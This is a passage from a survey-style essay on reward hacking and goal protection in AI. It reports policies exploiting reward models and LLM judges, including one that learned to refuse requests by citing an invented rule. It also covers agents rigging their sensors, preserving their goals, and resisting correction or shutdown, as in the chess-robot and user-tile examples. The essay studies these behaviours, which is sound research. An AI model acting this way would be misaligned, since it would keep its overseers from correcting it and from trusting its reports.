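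√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't support more than picking the best of those. The best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √(log n). By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the achievable gain by just 1.4. The rule also implies that developers should let the policy drift further only in proportion to log M. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, but left tests with human judges and fully trained policies to later work.

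### Language models as judges

Developers now often have a language model grade the answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether it helps for the judge to reason before grading. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its grades.

Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up with high grades from that judge and poor ones from the gold judge. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. When the judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, the policies' grades from the gold judge rose as well. But Liu and colleagues read the most successful policy's answers and found that it had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule against it and praise its own refusal. The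 gold judge kept giving these answers high grades even after they rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. The policy, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, also beat the baseline about 90 per cent of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

This result undermines the method that all these experiments share, because a gold model can measure over-optimisation only if the policy can't exploit it too. A graph of the gold grades would have shown steady improvement here. Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might break down once policies could manipulate their judges. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this.

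A judge may have many flaws, and a policy won't necessarily exploit the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference solution but sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. For each type of empty answer, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. If 2 per cent of a policy's 256 answers per training step are of one type and the judge accepts 60 per cent of them, that type earns about three rewards per step. Policies exploited a flaw in 12 runs of the main experiments. The type with the highest product took over first in all 12, while the type that the judge accepted most often did so in only six.

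A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9 per cent accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3 per cent in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the empty answers that the policies were producing. However, Lyu and colleagues had trained the policies to produce such answers occasionally. The original policy did so only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and without the extra training no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where honest successes are rare and a wrongly accepted answer therefore has a larger effect on training.

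### What comparisons cannot settle

Several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss. This ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of the answers stays the same. A more important ambiguity is that two reward functions can rank all the answers people have compared in the same way but rank the answers the policy gives later differently.

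Inferring goals from behaviour has the same difficulty. Leike and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a person does, because it makes every action equally good. Assumptions about how rational people are can narrow the possibilities, but the problem has no general solution.

People can also make the same choice for different reasons. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. In the first case an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

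Common methods of reward learning tend to misinterpret people's comparisons between short clips of an agent's behaviour, because they usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a robot that has to reach a treasure. Neither of two clips shows it getting there, so both contain zero reward, but people will prefer the clip in which the robot moves closer. The reward model can fit this choice only by rewarding closeness itself.

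Marklund and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by their long-term prospects, then with enough data the learned reward for each state is its long-term value plus a constant. The model therefore rewards being on the way to a goal as if it were reaching the goal. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and long-term value.

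Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. Suppose an agent starts in a waiting state, which it has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step. It then enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay for as long as it likes before reaching a goal worth 100 and returning to the waiting state. Suppose also that the reward model is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1.

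| Plan | Average reward according to the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the goal | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 5 | −1 |

The agent stays in the intermediate state for ever, which is the worst it could do. Any learned reward above about 1 for that state would have the same effect. This can happen when an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat or prolong a step towards it.

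In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent whose reward model had learned from human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there, instead of crossing it to get a key. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar failure in an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Its reward model learns from transcripts of good therapy, in which patients first resist a compulsion for a minute and then for longer. The therapist could collect reward indefinitely by repeatedly asking a patient to resist for one minute, whereas a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

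One remedy is to change the assumed model of how people choose between clips. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed scoring a clip by its rewards plus the long-term value of its final state, and learning both from the comparisons. The 2026 paper cautions that perfectly separating the two may be too difficult, and the example shows that even a small error can cause the problem.

### Ensembles

Designers can train several reward models and trust high scores less where the models' outputs differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls the general principle pessimism, meaning that the policy should get a lower reward when the reward estimate is less certain.

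An ensemble of reward models works only if its members make different mistakes. If they all overrate the same kind of answer, their agreement makes the wrong score look reliable. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining the scores substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the human labels were noisy. But it also describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They attributed this partly to all the members coming from the same language model.

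Running several large reward models throughout training also takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains one model to predict a range of possible rewards and uses the width of that range to measure uncertainty.

### Freezing or retraining the model

If the designers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, nothing the policy does can change it. The learning process is then uninfluenceable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues, but the model's errors are also permanent. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score fell sharply.

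*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports more mixed results from simulated tasks. A frozen reward model was good enough where the early data captured the true reward. In other cases the policy exploited the model's errors, and in the worst run the predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

The alternative is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, policies beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from their starting point had negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies that restarted from π_sft each time still had positive gold scores at such distances. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds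 worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, though ensembles came close to the best method when the reward models were larger.

For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every version. Policies that carried on from the previous round had trouble recovering after over-optimising. Gao and colleagues had predicted from their formula that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold score. Their prediction also implies that each extra round adds less than the one before, although they assumed that the policy carries on from round to round.

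Retraining has since spread to other kinds of generator. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a reward model on a video generator's current output. It attributes the exploitation of fixed reward models to a lack of training data on the kinds of output that optimisation leads the generator to produce, rather than to general inaccuracy.

How long to keep old comparisons depends on whether people's preferences change. Wolf and colleagues could safely keep all of theirs because the gold model's preferences never changed. *Controllable AI* describes a method for preferences that drift, which gives old comparisons exponentially less weight. The method's regret has a proven limit, but it gives more influence to the most recent judgements, which a policy has had the most opportunity to affect.

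A policy also can't change the standards of a fixed gold model, so these experiments test whether retraining keeps the reward model up to date, but not whether a policy can influence the people it learns from. The policy writes the answers that people compare, and Hahm and colleagues' experiment showed that an unwanted habit can become more common when it comes with better answers. People can correct a fault in the next round if they notice it, but if an answer misleads them, their mistaken preference becomes training data for the next reward model.

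The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the reward model trains directly against the policy's attempts to exploit it, without new human labels at every step. Involving people less often reduces both the policy's chances to influence them and their chances to correct the reward model.

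## Utility computed from a model of the world

The methods so far learn a goal from evidence, which can be misleading. In the second defence, the designers describe the goal, and the agent uses its own model of the world to judge how well the world meets it.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) develops this approach for agents that have to learn their model of the world. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting and reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model built from past observations. Watching a film changes what he sees and hears but not what he believes about the dogs, so it can't substitute for looking after them.

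Everitt and Hutter liken the choice between the two kinds of agent to the choice of whether to enter Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its users the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reinforcement learner would enter the machine, but an agent that cares about the state of the world would not.

### From history to utility

Dewey had said that a good utility function should use the agent's whole history to estimate what has probably happened in the world. Hibbard gives a recipe for building one. In the first step, the agent looks for the most probable explanation of its history h of actions and observations:

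λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q).

Here q is a program, possibly one that makes random choices, that might be producing the observations. P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the agent's actions. The prior ρ(q) is 2^(−length of q), which gives shorter programs more weight.

Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and ignores the agent's actions would produce this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would produce it with probability 0.125. These probabilities are so close that, after three observations, the choice between the programs would depend mostly on their lengths.

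In the second step, the agent uses the winning program, q₀ = λ(h), to calculate utility. As q₀ runs, it passes through a series of internal states z, which the agent does not see. The designers' function u_q₀(h, z) scores each possible series, and the agent averages the scores by their probabilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) × u_q₀(h, z).

The utility is still a function of the agent's history, so Hibbard's agent is formally one of Dewey's observation-utility maximisers. Because that history includes actions as well as observations, the agent can take into account that it switched on the delusion box itself. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker scores observations alone, so a forged observation counts as much as a real one.

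The first step is hard because no known algorithm finds the most probable program. A real agent would have to settle for a good one, for example by searching only programs up to a certain length.

### A world with a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example has three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At each step they change as follows:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value otherwise

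rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent receives two observations, o and p. Normally o shows s and p shows v, while r stays hidden. But the agent can enter a delusion box by setting an action variable, b, to true, which makes o and p show whatever values it chooses. A separate action, a, has no effect on the world and serves as a guess. The agent's utility at each step is 1 if a equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

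During a training phase, the agent's only aim is to learn how this world works. Apart from occasional random flips, o and p usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, which is too few to record a position in that cycle. And if the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it should be. The position must therefore be stored somewhere the agent can't observe. Hibbard wrote a program to test 1,458 simple candidate models against the cycle, and only the true rules fitted. The agent therefore very probably learns a model that includes r, although it has never seen r.

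It then switches to its real utility function. The second equation reduces to the probability, given the history, that the guess about r is right. An agent that keeps looking can always get this right, because rₜ equals sₜ₋₁, which it saw one step earlier. (Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts its accuracy at 0.99, but his own rules make it exact.)

If the agent turns the box on and leaves it on, it has to work forward from its last honest observation, and random flips that it can't see gradually spoil its guesses. A guess is wrong if an odd number of the flips that bear on it have happened. With m chances of such a flip, the guess is right with probability

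½ + ½ × 0.98ᵐ,

and m grows by four for every seven steps.

| Steps since the last honest observation | Expected utility at that step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 0.51 |

The agent's expected utility falls towards 0.5, which it could get by tossing a coin. Even a single blind step lowers it by 0.01. Because the forged observations have no effect on r, nothing makes up for this loss, and the agent leaves the box off.

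A reinforcement learner would do the opposite. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a gridworld with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with about 10¹⁶, far larger than any legitimate reward in the gridworld.

### When looking has no value

Hibbard's agent gains nothing from forged observations, and it loses by not seeing real ones. The loss depends on how much the agent still needs to find out.

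In his second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can see, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent guesses one step ahead, so it is right for three steps and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, it would average 0.5. Hibbard concludes that this agent won't delude itself either. But it needs to look only once every four steps, just after the variable may have changed, so it could spend the other three in the box and still average 0.875.

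Hibbard concedes that the loss of utility disappears in a deterministic world. If the 0.99 in the first example were 1, every entry in the right-hand column of the table would be 1. An agent that had learned the rules and the current state could then blind itself permanently and lose nothing. He replies in his 2015 book that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. The second example shows that this reply is incomplete, because randomness gives an agent a reason to look only when it affects the agent's utility. An agent with no reason to look has no reason to use the box either, but a small saving in effort could be enough to make it do so.

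### Utility functions that favour delusion

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. Everitt and Hutter give a short general argument that also makes explicit a condition both examples meet.

They divide the state of the world into an inner state š, such as the position on a chessboard, and the sensor's delusion function d. Suppose that the utility function u depends only on š. The expected utility of an action a is then

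V(a) = Σ_š B(š | a) × u(š),

where B(š | a) is the probability that a leads to š. The proof consists of adding up the probabilities of all the sensor settings that can accompany each inner state. The sensor drops out, so the agent gains nothing by rigging it.

A utility function over states need not meet this condition. Everitt and Hutter give the counterexample

u(š, d) = d(u′(š)),

where u′ produces the honest reward and d is whatever the sensor does to it. (The same function caused trouble earlier, as a candidate in a value learner's pool.) The agent can calculate this utility from its model of the world, as Hibbard recommends. But the utility is highest when the sensor always reports 1, so an agent with a perfectly accurate model will rig its sensor, knowing exactly what it is doing.

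Designers could write such a function by accident. In Hibbard's second example, the designers specify "the environment variable that is observed" and mean the variable s. If the agent matched this description to o, the observation itself, it would turn on the box and make o equal to whatever it had just guessed. It would then be right every time and score 1 instead of 0.875.

If rigging the sensor can never change the utility of a state by more than ε, the agent will give up at most ε of the utility it could have had without rigging it. Everitt and Hutter suggest one way to keep ε small. If the agent represents the world as a long string of bits, the designers could score every short stretch of the string by the same rule and add up the scores. The sensor would then affect only the few stretches that describe it. This assumes that the string is laid out like the world and that the designers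 care about all parts of the world about equally, as they might if the goal were to have happy people everywhere. Everitt and Hutter leave open how plausible these assumptions are.

### Describing a goal before the model exists

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. This is easy for chess, because they know the whole environment and can build in the model. If they knew nothing about the environment, they couldn't write a model-based utility function. Hibbard places the physical world between these cases. Designers know that it contains people, for example, so they can write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" and add pictures of him and other details. The agent then searches its model for something that matches this description.

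The description may fit nothing, or more than one thing. In the first example, "the environment variable that is not observed" picks out r only because the world has exactly one hidden variable. When the search fails, the agent either fails too or goes on exploring in the hope of a match. (A match can also break later, when the model changes, which is a separate problem.)

Errors in the model become errors in the utility. Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He points out that an agent with a model this bad will fail in simpler and more serious ways than wireheading. That is true of gross errors, but an agent might model most things well and still model the thing its designers care about poorly.

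Someone still has to write the utility function by hand, which Everitt and Hutter see as the main drawback. This is difficult for a vague goal such as making humans happy. The function also has to take the agent's internal representation as input, and the designers may not be able to read that representation.

In the forum post *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch describes replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function as strictly harder and strictly safer. One reader objected that a machine has only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility. Hibbard likewise accepts that no agent has direct access to its environment. But the objection applies more to honest mistakes than to deliberate forgery, because an agent knows about its own forgeries, as in Dewey's camera example. It has no such protection against a deception that its model doesn't include.

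### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea to reinforcement learning. An agent that plans ahead needs a predictive model, which forecasts its observations. The model usually condenses the agent's past into a belief state Bₜ. This could be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward is a function of this summary:

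Rₜ = R(Bₜ; Θ),

where Θ again stands for the settings of the reward function. Observations affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes. Hibbard's formula scores each possible state separately and then averages, whereas this reward function takes in the whole belief state and has to interpret it.

An agent that plans with its beliefs can still have an incentive to corrupt its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* considers such an agent that still receives its reward as a signal. If the agent can rewire the signal so that every later reward has the same high value, it gets more reward by doing so than by any course of action that leaves the signal alone. The agent may know that it has rewired the signal, but that knowledge doesn't affect the quantity it maximises.

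Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward computed from the whole history of observations O and actions A:

Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, ..., Oₜ; Θ).

Leike and colleagues' argument about acceptable histories implies that if a deterministic policy reliably does the task, some function of this kind can avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only for following that policy. But designers who knew the right policy could program it directly. Otherwise, they need a function that recognises a finished task however the agent did it, which is hard to write if the agent can influence what its observations mean.

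History-based rewards do not generally prevent function tampering either, because once the agent has installed a new reward function, the old one no longer determines the agent's reward.

### Fake diamonds

The gridworld with fake diamonds shows how these rewards differ. Under the standard reward function, the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

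A history-based reward function can prevent this by rewarding the agent only if it takes one step up, moves right to push the diamond into the goal area, and then stops. Visiting the tile that adds fakes would break this sequence and end the rewards.

A belief-based reward function could count the diamonds that the agent believes are in the goal area. This works only if the belief state keeps track of the real diamond behind the fakes. Everitt and colleagues argue that training a model to predict observations encourages this, because a fifth fake clears the agent's view, and what the agent sees after that depends on where the real diamond is. If the belief state does track the real diamond, the agent gains nothing from the fakes.

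This argument depends on the rule about the fifth fake. If the fakes were permanent, then once they filled the agent's view, its observations would no longer depend on the real diamond, and training would no longer push the model to track it. Everitt and colleagues state the general condition that some possible future observations must reveal progress on the task. A reward function can encourage the agent to seek such observations by giving reward only when the task is clearly complete.

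A history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can, because a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. But the belief state is more compact, and it contains everything the agent uses to plan. If the agent's plans depend on which diamonds are fake, that information must be somewhere in its belief state. The reward function still has to extract it correctly. If the function wrongly classifies some belief states as success, the original problem recurs, because the agent can earn reward by getting into those states.

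Everitt and colleagues reason about the gridworld but do not report training agents in it. They leave for future experiments the question of which kind of reward function is easier to design or train.

### When the predictive model changes

A belief-based reward function can also go wrong when the agent's way of representing the world changes. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the reward is the first number in the belief state. One predictive model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and the agent works to bring about state 1. A later model lists the states in the opposite order, so it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the agent starts working towards state 2, although nothing in the world has changed. Either tampering or ordinary further training could cause such a switch.

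How the agent responds to this depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that its later actions will follow from a later model, it may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, because doing so keeps those actions in line with its current goals. It could also let the model change and adjust its reward function to match.

An agent that preserves its model may resist training that would make the model more accurate. Hibbard describes a similar conflict in his 2015 book. He wants the agent to keep improving its model, and its utility function along with it, but the agent may calculate that it can best maximise its current utility function by removing these updates from its own design.

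Everitt and colleagues instead propose an agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its future actions. Such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model, whether to preserve it or to corrupt it. This holds only if the reward function stays fixed, the predictive model is private (it affects the world only through the agent's actions), and the agent does not count on learning about the world from its future models. The drawback is that the agent plans on a false assumption about its own future whenever its model is going to change.

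### Reading a language model's beliefs

Researchers have begun to use a language model's internal states as a source of reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this on hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. They used probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from a network's internal activity.

Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to label claims in the answers of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, as supported or hallucinated, and to judge Gemma's attempts to fix its mistakes. They trained probes on a frozen copy of Gemma to reproduce these judgements, then trained Gemma itself by reinforcement learning. Whenever a probe flagged a doubtful claim, Gemma maintained, retracted or corrected it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. Scoring an attempt with probes cost about a ninetieth as much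 as scoring it with Gemini.

The full system hallucinated 58 per cent less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The other 48 came from corrections and retractions, which require running the probes after training and using them to pick the best of 32 attempts each time.

During training, the probes read the frozen copy, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing how it represents truth. This has the same effect as keeping the predictive model fixed in Everitt and colleagues' scheme. But the trained model writes the text that the frozen copy processes, so it could learn wording that the probes wrongly score as a good correction. The reward also depends on what the frozen copy represents as true, not on a check of the claim against the world.

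## Judging changes to the goal by the present goal

The trained Gemma model could not modify the frozen copy that scored it, but an agent acting in the real world may be able to modify its own reward or utility function. A well-chosen goal gives no protection if the agent can gain by replacing it with one that is easier to satisfy. Whether the agent gains depends on which function is used to evaluate the future after the replacement.

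At time k, a standard agent maximises the rewards it expects to receive up to the last step m:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + ... + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that instead maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + ... + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

In current-reward optimisation, the agent scores every predicted state using Θₖ, the settings that hold when it decides. It can't alter Θₖ, because those settings were in place before it chose its action.

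In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a standard agent earns a reward of 2 per step by raising the diamond setting and bringing one of each object to the goal area. Under the starting settings (+1 for rocks, −1 for diamonds), the same state is worth 0, while a rock on its own is worth 1. An agent that scores its plans with the starting settings therefore gains nothing by raising the diamond setting.

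### Gödel machines and a chess counter

Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. It makes a rewrite only after proving that, under its present utility function, switching to the new code now has a higher expected utility than keeping the old code and searching for something better. People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. The answer is that the proof for the first rewrite already covers all the later ones it makes possible.

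This rule protects the utility function but not its inputs. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of reward signals from the environment. If the machine could maximise that sum by repeating one pleasurable action forever, it might delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. A robot whose utility is the number in the register can increase that number directly, but one whose utility is the number of games it actually wins has no reason to. Yampolskiy quotes a longer version, in which the machine uses its model of the world to examine a variant of itself that increments the register, and finds that this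 variant wins no more games.

The robot needs both protections, because judging changes by its present goal doesn't help if that goal is to have a large number in the register.

### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent's way of scoring plans leads it to preserve its goal. At every step, their agents choose an action in the world and can also choose the policy or utility function they will use next. In one example, a chess agent plays through a text interface with a bug that lets it submit a command making its utility function always return 1.

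| Agent | Function that scores a future step | Policy it expects to choose its later actions | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in place by then | Its present policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one in place by then | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent submits the command because a utility function that always returns 1 gives it the highest possible value. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). After the change, the agent no longer needs to play chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its false utility, which could make it hard to stop.

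The ignorant agent expects to keep acting as it does now, however it changes its own code. It therefore gives the same score to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, and may damage itself by accident.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that every policy the realistic agent adopts will act optimally by the agent's original utility function. If the agent adopted a policy that would do worse than the original policy after some possible observation, its expected utility would be lower than if it had kept the original, because it gives every possible observation a probability above zero. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt such a policy. The same argument applies at every step. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so an adopted policy may still contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

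Hibbard had proved that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain to do so. The 2016 result drops that requirement, so it allows harmless changes such as faster code. It still doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chessboard program to report false wins, because the hack changes the input to the utility function, not the function itself.

### Planning around a change of goal

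An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work, for example by bringing rocks to the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Such behaviour is time-inconsistent (TI), and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning for it. A TI-considering agent, which is another name for the realistic agent, predicts what it will do once its reward function has changed. Like the ignorant agent, a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions.

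The board shows how much this matters. The user tile is directly below the agent's starting position, and a wall blocks the way to the right. The shortest route to the rocks therefore crosses the user tile, which corrects the reward function, while walking around the user takes two extra moves. Suppose the agent can have one object in the goal area for 10 steps if it takes the direct route and for 8 if it takes the detour. By its starting settings, it scores the two routes as follows:

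| | Across the user tile | Around the user |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering agent | −10 | 8 |
| TI-ignoring agent | 10 | 8 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that after the correction it will fetch a diamond, which its present settings score at −1 per step. It therefore avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to fetch a rock either way, so it takes the shorter route. The user tile then corrects its settings, and it gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

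However, the TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek correction. If the user tile were out of its way, it would have no reason to go there, unlike a direct learner, which visits the user to learn the goal. It would also walk over a setting tile if the shortest route crossed one.

The TI-ignoring agent is also simpler to build, because a TI-considering agent has to work backwards from the last step, calculating what it would do under each reward function it might have by then. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, while some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may produce TI-considering ones.

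### What the claims assume

Everitt and colleagues claim that the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. This requires three assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world will develop. And it must score states of the world, not later versions of itself. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function is private and scores only states.

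An agent can have reason, by its present goal, to change that goal if others can see it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and then reveals this to its opponents. Taking revenge may set back the agent's old goal, but the threat can deter attacks, so the change can serve that goal overall. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that such changes would probably depend on how intelligent the agent is, and that strategic pressure might give many kinds of advanced AI similar components in their utility functions. An agent may also delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use if the function takes up a lot of memory.

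If the reward function carries information, a TI-considering agent may change it just to see how the user reacts. A TI-ignoring agent has no such motive because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

Omohundro also gives an example of a utility function that scores its own later versions. If an agent's utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, its best action is to rewrite that function. He considers this case obscure and thinks designers would probably avoid it. But Everitt and colleagues expect their assumptions to hold only in part in many settings.

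### The 99 per cent objection

Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent has to predict correctly what each change will do. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to be killed. Yampolskiy replies that in real life, an agent that finds a pill doesn't know what the pill does. If an agent judges changes to its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, one decision in a hundred will be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. A superintelligent machine making trillions of decisions per second would "go astray as soon as it is turned on".

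If the errors are independent, the chance of making none in n decisions is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for 100 decisions and less than 1 per cent for 500. To have an even chance of making a trillion decisions without an error, the agent would need an error rate of no more than about 7 per ten trillion decisions.

Yampolskiy treats every decision as one about self-modification and every error as unsafe. A machine can make trillions of decisions without considering a change to its goal. It can also err by rejecting a good change, in which case it only misses an improvement. A Gödel machine is designed to err in this direction, because it doesn't change its code until it has proved that the change is useful.

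This caution reduces the risk but does not remove it. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine could prove only that a rewrite is probably an improvement. Hibbard also accepts that an agent may make a mistake. A mistaken change of goal is harder to reverse than other mistakes, because the agent will then use the new goal to judge whether to change back.

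Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, tested the worry formally by making the realistic agent imperfect. In one version, the agent's choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss of future utility is

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

up to a constant factor. The loss grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A loss that lies t − 1 steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹ when the agent makes its decision, so a very large future loss can look no bigger than ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a loss of about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500, and everything the agent could have achieved, which is 100, after about 920.

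The loss does not grow in this way if the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge, because it makes no changes that look bad by that knowledge. With an error of ε = 0.01 in its knowledge of the human utility function, the worst-case loss is 2ε/(1 − γ) = 2, however long it runs. A constant loss can still be large. For the same error in the agent's beliefs about its environment, the corresponding formula gives a worst-case loss of 99.5 out of 100.

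Yampolskiy's agent misjudges what a change will do to itself. In Tětek and colleagues' model, the agent always knows which policy it is adopting, so such a misjudgement counts as an imperfect choice, the kind of error that can grow. Their result supports Yampolskiy's view that nearly perfect rationality is not enough, but not his claim that the machine would fail at once. They calculate worst cases and do not claim that every such agent would perform this badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can correct it.

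### Guarding the goal or correcting it

A realistic agent will resist people's attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function, because the correction lowers its expected utility as measured by the mistaken function. Omohundro expects even a chess robot to resist being switched off, since it can't play chess when it is off. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add that a realistic agent may stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

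An agent that guards its goal in this way has the same reason to resist a designer's correction as a hacker's edit, because either would lead it to pursue something other than its present goal. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to resist either, so someone else has to protect its reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

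The TI-ignoring agent also fails to prepare for correction, so it might destroy something that its next reward function will value. Agents that learn a hidden goal or use counterfactual reward can plan for several possible goals and may therefore be more careful, but they may ignore a correction they consider uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in an agent that plans for new evidence about its goal but ignores the possibility that people will change its learning process. This agent has no reason to resist such a change, so if the learning causes trouble, the user can replace the process with one that always outputs the current reward function.

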